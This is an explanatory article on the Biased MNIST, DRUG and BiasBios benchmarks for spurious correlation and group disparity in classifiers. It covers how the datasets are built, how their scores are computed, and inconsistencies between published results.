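# Biased MNIST, DRUG and BiasBios: three benchmarks for spurious correlation and group disparity in classifiers

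## What the three benchmarks contain and what they are used to judge

Machine-learning researchers use the datasets Biased MNIST, DRUG and BiasBios to test whether classifiers rely on misleading cues or perform worse for some groups than for others. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Biased MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, labelled with the digit. DRUG contains answers to a survey about drug use, labelled with how recently the respondent used cannabis. BiasBios contains short online biographies, labelled with the person's occupation. Debiasing methods change the data, the training or the predictions to try to reduce either fault, and researchers use scores on these datasets as evidence that the methods work.

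Of the three benchmarks, Biased MNIST shows reliance on a misleading cue most clearly. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, coloured the background of every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour, and in the harshest version 99.9% of the training images had their digit's colour. A neural network trained on these images in the ordinary way scored 100% on test images coloured by the same rule, but 10.4% on test images with random colours, where guessing would score 10%. Bahng and colleagues also trained a network whose filters cover one pixel at a time, so that it can detect colour but hardly any shape. It scored 10.0% on random colours, nearly the same as the ordinary network, which had the capacity to learn shapes.

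The reason lies in what ordinary training minimises. Plain training, the usual baseline, minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all training examples. Split by group, in the notation of Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that average is roughly

average loss = Σ P(g) × L(g)

where P(g) is the share of training examples in group g and L(g) is the mean loss within it. Take each pairing of a digit with a colour as a group. The 90 mismatched pairings together hold 0.1% of the training set, about 60 images out of 60,000, and a rule that looks only at colour gets everything else right. The average puts almost no pressure on those 60 images, so training settles on whichever feature is easier to learn. With 1% of images mismatched, or about 600, Bahng and colleagues' plain network reached 89.1% on random colours, so a few hundred exceptions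 can be enough on a task this simple. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same pattern on other image sets: where the cue was as simple as background brightness, plainly trained models relied on it almost exclusively.

### Misleading cues and unequal service

Background colour is the sensitive attribute of Biased MNIST, the property a tester uses to split the examples and look for unequal treatment. The term comes from fairness research, where the property is usually gender, race or age. A group is the set of examples that share a value of the sensitive attribute, and often a class label as well, for example sevens on their usual colour or female surgeons. The tie between colour and digit is a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere, because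 the cue is not what makes the label true. Bahng and colleagues suggest imagining a change to the cue and asking whether the label should change too, which it should not when only the background colour of a seven changes.

Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 machine-learning papers in the first round of their survey and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a cue because it was irrelevant to the task, it would not carry over to new data, a human would not use it, or using it would do harm. The first three objections apply to background colour, but the fourth does not. Harm is the main objection to using gender to predict occupation, which makes BiasBios a different sort of test.

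BiasBios comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 biographies from the web and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it recognised. A recruiter who used this classifier to search for surgeons would therefore see a profession even more male than it already is. The difference in recognition rates is a group disparity, meaning that the classifier works better for one group than for another. Across 28 occupations, the gap between the sexes had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women in the occupation.

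The relation between gender and occupation in BiasBios comes from the biographies themselves, and a new sample from the web would probably show much the same relation. The concern that the cue may fail elsewhere is therefore weaker than it is for coloured digits. Even a flawless classifier would label a larger share of women than of men as nurses. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) makes the general point that when the label depends on the attribute, a perfect classifier can violate statistical parity, which requires every group to receive each prediction at the same rate. Anyone who scores a classifier on BiasBios therefore has to decide which differences count as faults. The same decision arises with DRUG, which also uses gender as the sensitive attribute and data from real people.

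### Either fault can occur without the other

A misleading cue need not separate one group of people from another. Bell and Wang discuss a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. If those hospitals saw men and women in equal proportions, the detector would fail both sexes equally often, and an audit by sex would find no gap. Even a classifier that uses gender itself may show no gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried scrubbing biographies, or deleting first names, pronouns and titles, before classifying them. Their neural network still gave weight to the word "women", including in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well.

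For the converse case, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, studied a classifier of skin conditions that missed acne more often in older patients. Acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, so the model could plausibly have been using age as a shortcut. They trained many versions of the model to encode more or less information about age, and found that the disparity did not reliably change with the amount encoded. They concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. The evidence for this is somewhat weak, since the rank correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.07), not far from the −0.224 (p = 0.016) that they counted as a shortcut in a chest X-ray task.

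The same work reports a cleaner result for X-ray models that all encoded age about equally well. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age in models trained on data where age and disease were unrelated, and by 47% in models trained on data where the two were linked. Finding that a model encodes an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the model is unfair. Disparities can also arise when a model doesn't use gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women in the same occupation may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things, which would make one group's biographies harder to classify.

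Some researchers prefer to treat the two faults as one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) observes that worst-group accuracy, a common score in work on spurious correlations, can also measure fairness. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, goes further and defines bias in general as I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information that the attribute A carries about the prediction Ŷ once the true label Y is known. It is zero when predictions do not vary with the attribute among examples with the same true label. The attribute can be either colour or gender, which explains why a single score can apply to all three benchmarks.

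Mehta claims more broadly that problems with similar values of this quantity are similarly harmful, so a debiasing method can be transferred between them. This is harder to accept, partly because of the paper's own figures. It lists an observed difference in worst-group accuracy of 3.7 points between CelebA (photographs of celebrities, labelled here by hair colour) and Adult (US census records labelled by income), but its baseline results for plain training are 47.2% on CelebA and 71.2% on Adult, a difference of 24 points. Mehta also acknowledges that the equivalence fails when the supposedly spurious feature is causal. Brown and colleagues stress that this is often possible in medicine. For example, breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that ignored sex could well be worse.

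### Why these three datasets appear together

Park, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, use all three in one study, in the following form.

| Dataset | Training examples | Classes | Sensitive attribute | Training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 60,000 images | 10 digits | background colour | 5 |
| DRUG | about 1,300 survey records | 6 levels of cannabis use | gender | 3 |
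| BiasBios | 253,000 biographies | 25 occupations | gender | 5 |

Park, Kim and Whang needed datasets with enough classes to introduce in stages, and with a sensitive attribute separate from the class. This ruled out many datasets common in the fairness literature, including COMPAS (criminal reoffending), Adult and Jigsaw (toxic online comments), which have only two classes each and so leave nothing to add after the first stage. They also excluded CelebA because they treat each celebrity as a class, so no class contains both men and women. Mehta could use CelebA because the label there is hair colour, and each class includes both sexes. The three benchmarks were therefore chosen for their format rather than to sample the range of biases a classifier might meet, and good results on all three are weaker evidence of generality than the variety of images, tables and text might suggest.

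In class-incremental learning, a model trains in stages, each of which adds new classes, and it must still recognise the old ones. This avoids retraining from scratch every time data arrive, which takes a lot of computation. Park, Kim and Whang add two digits per stage on Biased MNIST and five occupations per stage on BiasBios. A model that trains only on the new classes soon loses accuracy on the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The common remedy is replay, which mixes a small buffer of old examples into later training; Park, Kim and Whang keep 32 examples per group. As an example of how fairness may also be lost, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2023), in *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning*, describe a résumé screener that is fair for software engineers but may stop being fair when a company extends it to sales or marketing, where the proportions of men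 and women differ.

Forgetting can also create disparities of its own. Park, Kim and Whang approximate the effect of one training step on an old group G as

new loss of G ≈ old loss of G − η × (g_G · g_new)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g_G and g_new are the average gradients of the old group and the new data. A gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest. When the two gradients are more than 90° apart, their dot product is negative and the loss on G goes up. In a toy example with two old classes and one new one, the new class resembled one of the old classes. Its gradient was 127° from the similar class's gradient and 88° from the other's. During training, accuracy fell on the similar class and held steady on the other. If the two old classes are replaced by men and women in one occupation, the result is a gender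 gap. The approximation is poor at the start of a stage, when unfamiliar classes have just been added, and improves as training goes on.

In the staged setting, a disparity on Biased MNIST may reflect reliance on colour, uneven forgetting, or both. In Bahng and colleagues' original test, the network is trained on all ten digits at once, so forgetting does not affect the result.

### Families of debiasing method

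Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others. Group DRO, a widely used reweighting method, minimises the largest group loss L(g) instead of the average loss. Fairness-aware Sample Weighting (FSW), by Park, Kim and Whang, chooses a weight for each new example to limit uneven forgetting.

In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. FaIRL, a system by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, works this way.

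Other methods remove information from representations without an adversary. Some find the directions that encode the attribute and project them out. ReBias, which Bahng and colleagues introduced with Biased MNIST, penalises statistical dependence between the classifier and a network built to pick up only the cue.

Methods that adjust predictions after training correct the scores group by group and leave the trained representation unchanged. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tried this on a detector of collapsed lungs that had learned to look for chest drains, a treatment for the condition. They measured how often the model ranked a sick patient above a healthy one, where chance is 0.5. On cases in which drain and disease disagreed, correction raised the figure from 0.23 to 0.73, which suggests that the model had learned the real signs of disease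 in ordinary training but gave the drain more weight. On cases in which they agreed, the figure fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The test sets held only 100 images, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. The correction also requires knowing each case's group at the moment of prediction, which is easy for a chest drain but for a biography means supplying the person's gender, the information that scrubbing is meant to remove.

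## How Biased MNIST is built

MNIST supplies 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey. Bahng and colleagues assign each digit its own background colour from a set of ten. A training image of the digit y gets the colour assigned to y with probability ρ, and otherwise gets one of the other nine colours. The parameter ρ (rho) is the correlation strength:

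P(assigned colour | digit y) = ρ

P(any one of the other colours | digit y) = (1 − ρ) / 9

At ρ = 1, each digit always appears on its own background colour. At ρ = 0.1, all ten colours are equally common behind every digit, so the background carries no information about the label. Bahng and colleagues train at ρ = 0.99, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.999.

A training image is bias-aligned if its background is the colour assigned to its digit, and bias-conflicting otherwise. The expected number of bias-conflicting images is 60,000 × (1 − ρ). The table lists this number for each ρ, along with the accuracy Bahng and colleagues report for plain training.

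| ρ | Conflicting training images | Average per mismatched pairing | Accuracy, biased test | Accuracy, unbiased test | Implied accuracy on conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 6.7 | 100% | 89.1% | 87.9% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 3.3 | 100% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| 0.997 | 180 | 2.0 | 100% | 33.4% | 26.0% |
| 0.999 | 60 | 0.7 | 100% | 10.4% | 0.4% |

At ρ = 0.999, the 60 conflicting images cannot cover all 90 mismatched digit-colour pairings, so at least 30 pairings never occur in training. If each image's colour is drawn independently, the expected number of missing pairings is about 46. A network trained on this set has to recognise pairings it has never seen, such as a four on the seven's colour.

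### The two test sets

Bahng and colleagues score each network twice. The biased test set repeats the colouring of the training set, as happens whenever a researcher splits one collection of data at random into training and test parts. The unbiased test set has ρ = 0.1, with the same number of images in each of the 100 pairings of digit and colour, or about 100 images per pairing. Accuracy on it is therefore a fixed mixture:

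unbiased accuracy = 0.1 × A + 0.9 × C

where A is accuracy on aligned test images and C is accuracy on conflicting ones. The last column of the table solves this for C, taking A as 100%.

At ρ = 0.999, the network gets nearly all of the aligned images right and almost none of the conflicting ones, because it predicts the digit associated with the background colour. Random guessing would give a similar overall accuracy to the network's 10.4%, but it would get 10% of each group right. The 33.4% at ρ = 0.997 likewise combines two very different accuracies, 100% on aligned images and 26% on conflicting ones.

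Bahng and colleagues describe the biased test set as having the same ρ as the training set, but their results suggest that it held only aligned images. Their network with one-pixel filters, which evidently used only colour, scored 100% on the biased test at every ρ. If 1% of the test images had had the wrong colour, as ρ = 0.99 implies, it would have scored about 99%. The discrepancy hardly matters at such high values of ρ. At 0.8, however, it would raise the score of a classifier that uses only colour by 20 percentage points, so anyone who runs the biased test at lower values should check how the code builds the test set.

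### How plain training fails

Raising ρ from 0.99 to 0.999 leaves 540 fewer conflicting images in the 60,000-image training set, and accuracy on conflicting test images falls from 88% to almost zero. Accuracy also varies widely between runs in the middle of that range. At ρ = 0.997, the standard error over three runs was 12.1 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. At ρ = 0.99, the standard error was 0.1 points.

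The baseline also differs between papers. *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) reports that plain training on the same dataset with the same four-layer convolutional architecture gives 90.8%, 79.5%, 62.5% and 11.8% as ρ rises. The first and last figures are close to the original ones, but the figure at ρ = 0.997 is 29 points higher. The gap is probably due to chance and to training details such as batch size, which was 256 images in the original work and 128 in *BAdd*. Bahng and colleagues' ReBias scored 64.2% at this ρ, which is almost double their own baseline but less than two points above the one in *BAdd*.

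Sarridis and colleagues also explain why a network that meets conflicting images in every pass through the data may still fail to learn from them. Let σ be the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. Under the usual loss, −log σ, one example pushes a parameter θ in proportion to

(1/σ) × ∂σ/∂θ

Once the network has learned the colour rule, σ is close to 1 for aligned images and hardly changes with θ, so these images have almost no effect on updates to θ. A conflicting image has a small σ and a large effect, so it moves the network away from the colour rule. This lowers σ for the aligned images, which vastly outnumber the conflicting ones, and in the next batch they move the network back. Sarridis and colleagues plotted the loss on aligned images over about 12,000 training steps and found repeated spikes, as expected from this explanation.

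Batch size may help explain why the collapse is so steep. With 256 images per batch and ρ = 0.99, an average batch has 2.6 conflicting images, and only 8% of batches have none. At ρ = 0.999, about 77% of batches have none, so an update that makes the network rely less on colour is usually followed by a batch in which colour predicts every label. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it directly.

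The networks' internal representations also suggest that plain training makes them rely on colour. Sarridis and colleagues put each test digit on ten different coloured backgrounds and compared the network's representations of the results. A network that ignored colour would give them a cosine similarity of 1. Plain training gave 0.889 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.416 at ρ = 0.999. In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) plotted the representations from a plainly trained network and found that they clustered by background colour rather than by digit. The clusters are distinct enough that Barbano and colleagues use them to guess each training image's colour group when the groups are unlabelled.

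Barbano and colleagues follow earlier work in calling a bias malignant when the cue is easier to learn than the task, and benign when the task is easier. With a benign bias, the network learns the task and the cue does little harm. Background colour on MNIST is about as malignant as a cue can be, since one corner pixel is enough to identify it. This makes the dataset a clear demonstration, but a method may succeed on it by exploiting the cue's simplicity. ReBias, for example, depends on a network that relies only on the cue, which is easy to build for background colour.

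### Different datasets under one name

A score labelled "Biased MNIST" can come from any of several versions of the dataset. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced the version furthest from the original, a new dataset with the same name. The table compares the main versions, and its last column gives the score of a classifier that uses only a single misleading cue.

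| Version | Misleading cues | Aligned in training | Aligned in test | Score from one cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahng and colleagues | background colour | 99% to 99.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | background colour | 80% to 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Park, Kim and Whang | background colour | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Sarridis and colleagues (FB-Biased-MNIST) | background and digit colour | 90% to 99% each | 10% each | 10% |
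| Shrestha and colleagues | seven, including colours, textures and position | 70% each | 10% each | 10% |

Park, Kim and Whang train at ρ = 0.95, which leaves 3,000 conflicting images, five times as many as in the mildest of the original settings. In their test set, half of the images have the assigned colour and half have one of the other colours. If t is the share of aligned images in a test set, and A and C are the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images, overall accuracy is t × A + (1 − t) × C, so a classifier's score depends on t. A classifier that recognises every aligned image and 60% of the conflicting ones would score 80% on this test and 64% on the original unbiased test. A reader needs separate values for A and C to convert one score to the other.

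Their network has two fully connected layers of 256 units each, instead of four convolutional layers, and trains for 15 passes through each stage's data instead of 80 through the whole set. Training in stages also changes how useful colour is. The first stage has two digits and about 12,000 images, of which about 600 are conflicting. Only about 67 of those have the colour assigned to the stage's other digit, and so contradict a rule that separates the two digits by colour. That rule is right for 99.4% of images with either of the two assigned colours, although ρ is 0.95. The remaining 533 or so have colours assigned to later digits. Those colours are equally rare on both current digits, so the network must use shape to classify these images.

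Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, who also train in five stages of two digits, use ρ = 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 and test on colours drawn at random from all ten. In training, an image that does not get its assigned colour gets "a randomly chosen color". This wording leaves open whether the random draw can return the assigned colour. If it can, the true correlation strength is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/10

or 0.82 for a nominal 0.8 and 0.955 for a nominal 0.95. Every setting then has a tenth fewer conflicting images than it appears to have, for example 2,700 instead of 3,000. They write that they follow the original construction, where the draw has to exclude the assigned colour, since otherwise ρ = 0.1 would not make colour and digit independent. The stricter reading is therefore more likely. The difference is modest in any case, but someone who wants to reproduce their numbers should settle it from the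 code.

Two other versions add a second colour. In FB-Biased-MNIST, Sarridis and colleagues colour the digit as well as the background, and link each colour to the label with the same strength of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99. Plain training scores 82.5%, 57.9% and 25.5% respectively on the unbiased test. They report 90.8% at 0.99 with background colour alone, so the second cue lowers the score by 65 points. The reason may be that so few training images lack both cues. If the two colours are drawn independently, the probability that neither matches the label is (1 − ρ)², which leaves about six training images at 0.99. At 0.9 it leaves 600, as many as the one-colour version has at 0.99. Multi-Color MNIST, which Li, Hoogs and Xu introduced in 2022, also has two colour cues, but puts them on the left and right halves of the background.

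Shrestha and colleagues objected that a benchmark with a single cue is too easy a test for methods meant for real data. Each of their images is a 3 by 3 grid of cells, with the digit in one cell and distracting shapes in others. Seven variables depend on the digit: background colour, digit colour, the digit's position, the shape of the distractors, their colour, the type of texture and its colour. Each variable takes the value assigned to the digit with probability 0.7, and otherwise one of nine other values. (By their description every variable has ten values, although a 3 by 3 grid has only nine positions.)

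If the seven draws are independent, all seven cues agree with the label in 0.7⁷ = 8.2% of training images, and none does in 0.3⁷ = 0.02%. At least four agree in 87%, so a network could classify at least 87% of the training set correctly by choosing the digit that most of the cues indicate, even though no cue is right more than 70% of the time. Each cue is much weaker than in the original dataset, but a method that removes only one still leaves six others for the network to use.

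Plain training scores 42.0% on the unbiased version of this test. Shrestha and colleagues also compared accuracy between images where a given variable is aligned and images where it is not. For digit colour, accuracy was 74.6% on aligned images and 38.7% on the rest. The gaps for background colour, texture and the distractors were between 25 and 31 points, but the gap for position was only 7. They suspected that convolutional networks are poor at using position, and checked by adding layers that feed pixel coordinates into the network. Across the methods they tested, the position gap rose from a range of 2.2 to 8.7 points to a range of 11.1 to 25.6. Whether a planted correlation misleads a network therefore depends on the architecture, and a small gap may only mean that the network could not detect the cue.

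Shrestha and colleagues count 10ᵏ groups when a method receives labels for k of the variables, or ten million for all seven. Their definition of a group for reweighting also includes the digit, which would make the number ten times larger. With either count, nearly every group is empty in a training set the size of MNIST and most of the others hold one image, so a method that balances groups has little to balance.

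Papers also differ in what they call Colored MNIST, an older dataset with the same kind of colour cue. Shrestha and colleagues note that it is a ten-class task in some papers and a two-class task in others, with digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9.

### Groups that depend on the label

Accuracy on the unbiased test set can be measured without defining groups, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi treat high accuracy on it as in itself evidence of fairness. Park, Kim and Whang compute disparities between groups, so they define two groups for each digit, one of images with the digit's assigned colour and one of images with any other colour.

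If each colour were one group, comparing overall accuracy across groups would not reveal that a classifier relies on colour. Suppose a classifier uses only the background colour, and all pairings of digit and colour are equally common in the test set. It predicts the same digit for every image with a given background, so its accuracy is 10% on every colour and an audit by colour shows no disparity. Comparing colours within a single digit does show one, because the classifier recognises every seven on the colour for which it predicts seven and none on the other colours.

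Comparing the ten colours within each digit would also reveal this, but the measured disparity would be smaller. Park, Kim and Whang measure equalized-odds (EO) disparity, which for each digit is the average distance between each group's accuracy and the digit's overall accuracy. For the colour-only classifier, it is 0.18 with ten colour groups and 0.5, the largest possible value, with their two groups. The two groups are also larger. At ρ = 0.95, a digit has about 300 conflicting training images, but only about 33 in each wrong colour.

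Under their definition, an image's group depends on its digit as well as its colour, whereas in ordinary fairness data a person's gender is the same whatever their occupation. A red background falls in the "assigned" group for one digit and in the "other" group for the remaining nine, so nobody can tell an image's group without knowing its digit. The group also adds to what the colour reveals about the digit. If the group is "assigned", the colour identifies the digit, and if it is "other", the colour rules one digit out. A classifier that uses only colour but is also given the group would score 55.6% on Park, Kim and Whang's test instead of 50%, and 20% on the original unbiased test instead of 10%. A classifier that can also read shapes would gain more, because the group would indicate when the colour identifies the digit.

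Leaking the label through the group does no harm when a method uses groups only in training, where the labels are known anyway, as Park, Kim and Whang's own method, FSW, does. It is a problem for methods that adjust each prediction according to the group. Park, Kim and Whang add one such correction, ε-fair, to several methods trained in stages. On Biased MNIST it raised the accuracy of one of them, iCaRL, from 80.2% to 94.4%, the same as plain training on all the data at once. On DRUG, where the group is the respondent's gender, adding ε-fair to iCaRL lowered accuracy slightly, from 44.4% to 42.7%. Corrections for fairness usually lower accuracy somewhat, and a label leak could produce a gain like the one on Biased MNIST. The correction may also have repaired an imbalance between old and new digits. Until someone reruns the test without the group at prediction time, the 94.4% is weak evidence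 that the correction helps.

The definition also makes demographic-parity (DP) disparity, a common fairness score, nearly useless on this dataset. DP disparity measures how much the share of predictions given to each class differs between groups. The colour-only classifier predicts all ten digits about equally often for both aligned and conflicting images, so its DP disparity is close to zero. The published figures show the same pattern. Before correction, iCaRL had an EO disparity of 0.365, the highest among the methods compared, but a DP disparity of only 0.015.

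Every digit in Biased MNIST has both aligned and conflicting images, so testers can make the comparison they need, between the two kinds of image within each class. Because this comparison is possible, Biased MNIST need not be ruled out by the objection that led Park, Kim and Whang to exclude CelebA, that the sensitive attribute depends on the label.

Another problem is that the published disparities may not follow the stated formula. For plain training on all the data at once, Park, Kim and Whang report an accuracy of 94.4% and an EO disparity of 0.108. If half of each digit's test images are aligned, the digit's overall accuracy lies midway between the two groups' accuracies, and the better group's accuracy is the overall figure plus the disparity. That gives 105.2%, which is impossible. They may instead have computed the full difference between the groups, which would put the groups' accuracies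 at about 99.8% and 89.0%. Alternatively, conflicting images may make up no more than about a quarter of the test set. The first explanation also fits the other methods' figures, but only the code can confirm it. Until someone checks the code, their Biased MNIST disparities are safer to compare with one another than with values others compute from the stated formula.

### What a reported score has to come with

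To interpret a Biased MNIST score, a reader needs the following from its authors:

- Which dataset they used: the original with coloured backgrounds, a version with two colours, or the grid with seven variables. A citation is better than the name alone.
- The value of ρ in training, and whether the "other" colours exclude the assigned one. The number of conflicting images answers both questions at once.
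- The share of aligned images in the test set, or better, separate accuracies for aligned and conflicting images, from which a reader can work out the score for any mixture.
- The definition of the groups behind any disparity score, and whether the method receives group membership in training, when choosing settings, or at prediction.
- The score of plain training with the same architecture, optimiser and number of passes, over enough runs to show the spread. Around ρ = 0.997 three runs are too few. Even the optimiser can matter as much as a debiasing method: at that ρ, Bahng and colleagues cite results in which replacing Adam with a variant called AdamP raised ReBias from 63.0% to 70.9%.
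- The colouring of the validation set, the images used to choose settings such as the learning rate. Shrestha and colleagues choose settings by unbiased accuracy, and Barbano and colleagues assume that an unbiased validation set is available. Either choice gives the method information about the test that a user with only biased data would lack.
- For training in stages, the digits in each stage, and whether the score is the accuracy after the last stage or the average over all stages. For one version of FaIRL at ρ = 0.95, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report 59.3% after the last stage and 75.7% on average.

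## How DRUG is prepared

Any link between gender and cannabis use in DRUG comes from the people who answered the survey, whereas researchers who use Biased MNIST set the correlation between colour and digit themselves. Researchers do choose how to turn the DRUG survey into a classification task, so two papers based on it can use different drugs, classes and sensitive attributes.

### The survey

*The Five Factor Model of personality and evaluation of drug consumption risk* (Fehrman, Mirkes and colleagues, 2015) describes the data collection. Elaine Fehrman ran an anonymous online survey from March 2011 to March 2012, which the team used to study whether personality predicts drug use. They recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know. Everyone had to declare that they were at least 18.

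Of the 2,051 people who took part, 166 failed a validity check in the middle of the questionnaire. The team presumed they were not paying attention and removed them, which left 1,885. The questionnaire also asked about Semeron, a drug that does not exist, to identify people who exaggerate their drug use. Nine of the 166 claimed to have taken it. Claiming Semeron does not seem to have been a reason for removal, since the validity check accounts for everyone removed. The documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Drug Consumption (Quantified)* (2016), a public copy of the data, confirms this by reporting that eight of the remaining 1,885 say they have used Semeron. They are only 0.4% of the sample, but anyone who removes them should say so.

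Each record has 12 inputs, and seven of them are psychological scores. A 60-item questionnaire measures neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Two shorter questionnaires measure impulsivity and sensation seeking. The other five inputs are age band, gender, education, country of residence and ethnicity.

The survey covered 18 real substances, from heroin to caffeine and chocolate. For each one, respondents said they had never used it, had used it over a decade ago, or had used it in the last decade, year, month, week or day. The answer records only how recently they used it, not how often, so someone who tried cannabis for the first time yesterday is in the same class as someone who smokes it every day.

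### How categories become numbers

Most classifiers need numerical inputs, so the public file replaces every category with a number. For inputs with a natural order, such as age and education, Fehrman and colleagues assume that a normally distributed quantity lies behind the categories. Let pᵢ be the share of respondents in category i, counting from the lowest. The code for that category is

qᵢ = Φ⁻¹(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ/2)

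where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard normal curve that has the stated share of the area below it. The code is therefore the point that would split the people in the category into two equal halves. The counts for age show how this works.

| Age band | Respondents | Share in lower bands plus half of this one | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 643 | 17.1% | −0.95 |
| 25–34 | 481 | 46.9% | −0.08 |
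| 35–44 | 356 | 69.1% | 0.50 |
| 45–54 | 294 | 86.3% | 1.09 |
| 55–64 | 93 | 96.6% | 1.82 |
| 65 and over | 18 | 99.5% | 2.59 |

The codes measure a person's position within this sample, not years of age. The codes for the 25–34 and 35–44 bands are 0.58 apart, while those for 55–64 and 65 and over are 0.77 apart. A second survey with a different age mix would produce different codes, so applying a classifier trained on this file to new people requires the original conversion table. The collectors also computed the codes from all 1,885 respondents, including those a researcher later puts in the test set. This leaks a little information about the test inputs but none about the labels, so it is unlikely to matter.

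Gender, country and ethnicity have no natural order, so the collectors used a different procedure for them:

1. They set these three inputs aside and computed principal components of the rest. These are the directions along which respondents vary most, and the collectors kept only components with above-average variance.
2. They found the average position of each category, for example all respondents from Canada, on those components.
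3. They drew the line along which these averages vary most, and used each category's position on it as its code.

This works poorly for small categories. The ethnicity codes are −1.11 for Black respondents, −0.50 for Asian respondents and −0.32 for white respondents, but 1.91 for respondents of mixed Black and Asian background. Only three people are in that last category, so its code probably reflects their individual personalities, ages and education. A linear model treats the codes as a scale, with these three people at one end and Black respondents at the other. Fehrman and colleagues also tried dummy coding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column and is safer for ethnicity and country.

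The problem does not affect gender, because gender has only two codes, 0.48246 for women and −0.48246 for men. A classifier can read a person's gender directly from the column.

### Seven answers, six classes

Fehrman and colleagues count cannabis users cumulatively. They report that 1,265 people had used it within the last decade, 999 within the last year, 788 within the last month and 648 within the last week. Subtracting each figure from the one before gives the number of people whose last use fell in each period. The repository's documentation also separates the last day from the last week, and divides the remaining 620 people into those who had never used cannabis and those who had used it over a decade ago.

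| Answer for cannabis | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 413 | 21.9% |
| Over a decade ago | 207 | 11.0% |
| In the last decade | 266 | 14.1% |
| In the last year | 211 | 11.2% |
| In the last month | 140 | 7.4% |
| In the last week | 185 | 9.8% |
| In the last day | 463 | 24.6% |

Park, Kim and Whang list six classes, leaving out "in the last week", and do not explain what happened to the 185 people who gave this answer. The repository's documentation lists all seven classes, so the change did not come from there. They use 70% of the data for training and give the size of the training set as 1.3 thousand. With all 1,885 respondents, 70% is 1,320, but without the 185 it is 1,190, which would round to 1.2 thousand. They therefore more likely merged the answer into another class than removed these people, although they may have calculated the size before removing anyone.

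The choice affects how a score should be read. A classifier that always predicts the most common class would be right for 27% of respondents if the 185 were dropped, 34% if they were merged into the "last day" class, and 25% if they were merged into the "last month" class. Someone who wants to reproduce the published results should first ask for the class counts.

Six classes are also much harder to predict than two. Fehrman and colleagues separated people who had used cannabis in the last decade from everyone else, and recognised more than 75% of each group. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because they used the same test to report it and to choose the best classifier for each drug from many candidates, including 166 million variants of decision tree. Park, Kim and Whang report 44.2% for plain training on all the data at once. This is not surprising, since personality and education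 may help to indicate whether someone uses cannabis but can hardly reveal whether they last used it yesterday or three weeks ago.

The task ignores the order of the classes. Predicting "last day" counts as one error whether the person last used cannabis a month ago or has never used it. Accuracy could therefore be equal for women and men even if the wrong predictions for men were usually further from the correct class.

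### Training in stages on a small table

The six classes and two genders make 12 groups. Park, Kim and Whang do not say which two classes they introduce together at each stage. The pairing probably matters, because neighbouring classes such as "last year" and "last month" should be harder to separate than "never used" and "last day".

The framework assumes that the replay buffer is much smaller than the data for a stage, which is true of the other two benchmarks but doubtful for DRUG. The average group in DRUG has about 110 training examples, and the buffer keeps 32 of them, or 29%. In Biased MNIST, the average group has 3,000 training images, so 32 is about 1%. "Last month" has about 98 training examples if no one joins it from "last week". If half of them are women, the buffer keeps roughly two thirds of each gender's examples. DRUG is therefore a mild test of forgetting, since a method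 that replays so much of the old data is less likely to forget it.

The test set is also small, with about 565 people. About 42 of them would be in the "last month" class, or 21 of each gender if the class is evenly split, so misclassifying one person changes a group's accuracy by almost five percentage points.

Unlike MNIST, the survey has no fixed test set, so each research team divides the 1,885 records itself. Two teams that both report a 70/30 split will usually have tested on different sets of people. Publishing the record numbers of the test set would solve this, because every row in the public file is numbered.

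### Gender as an input and as the sensitive attribute

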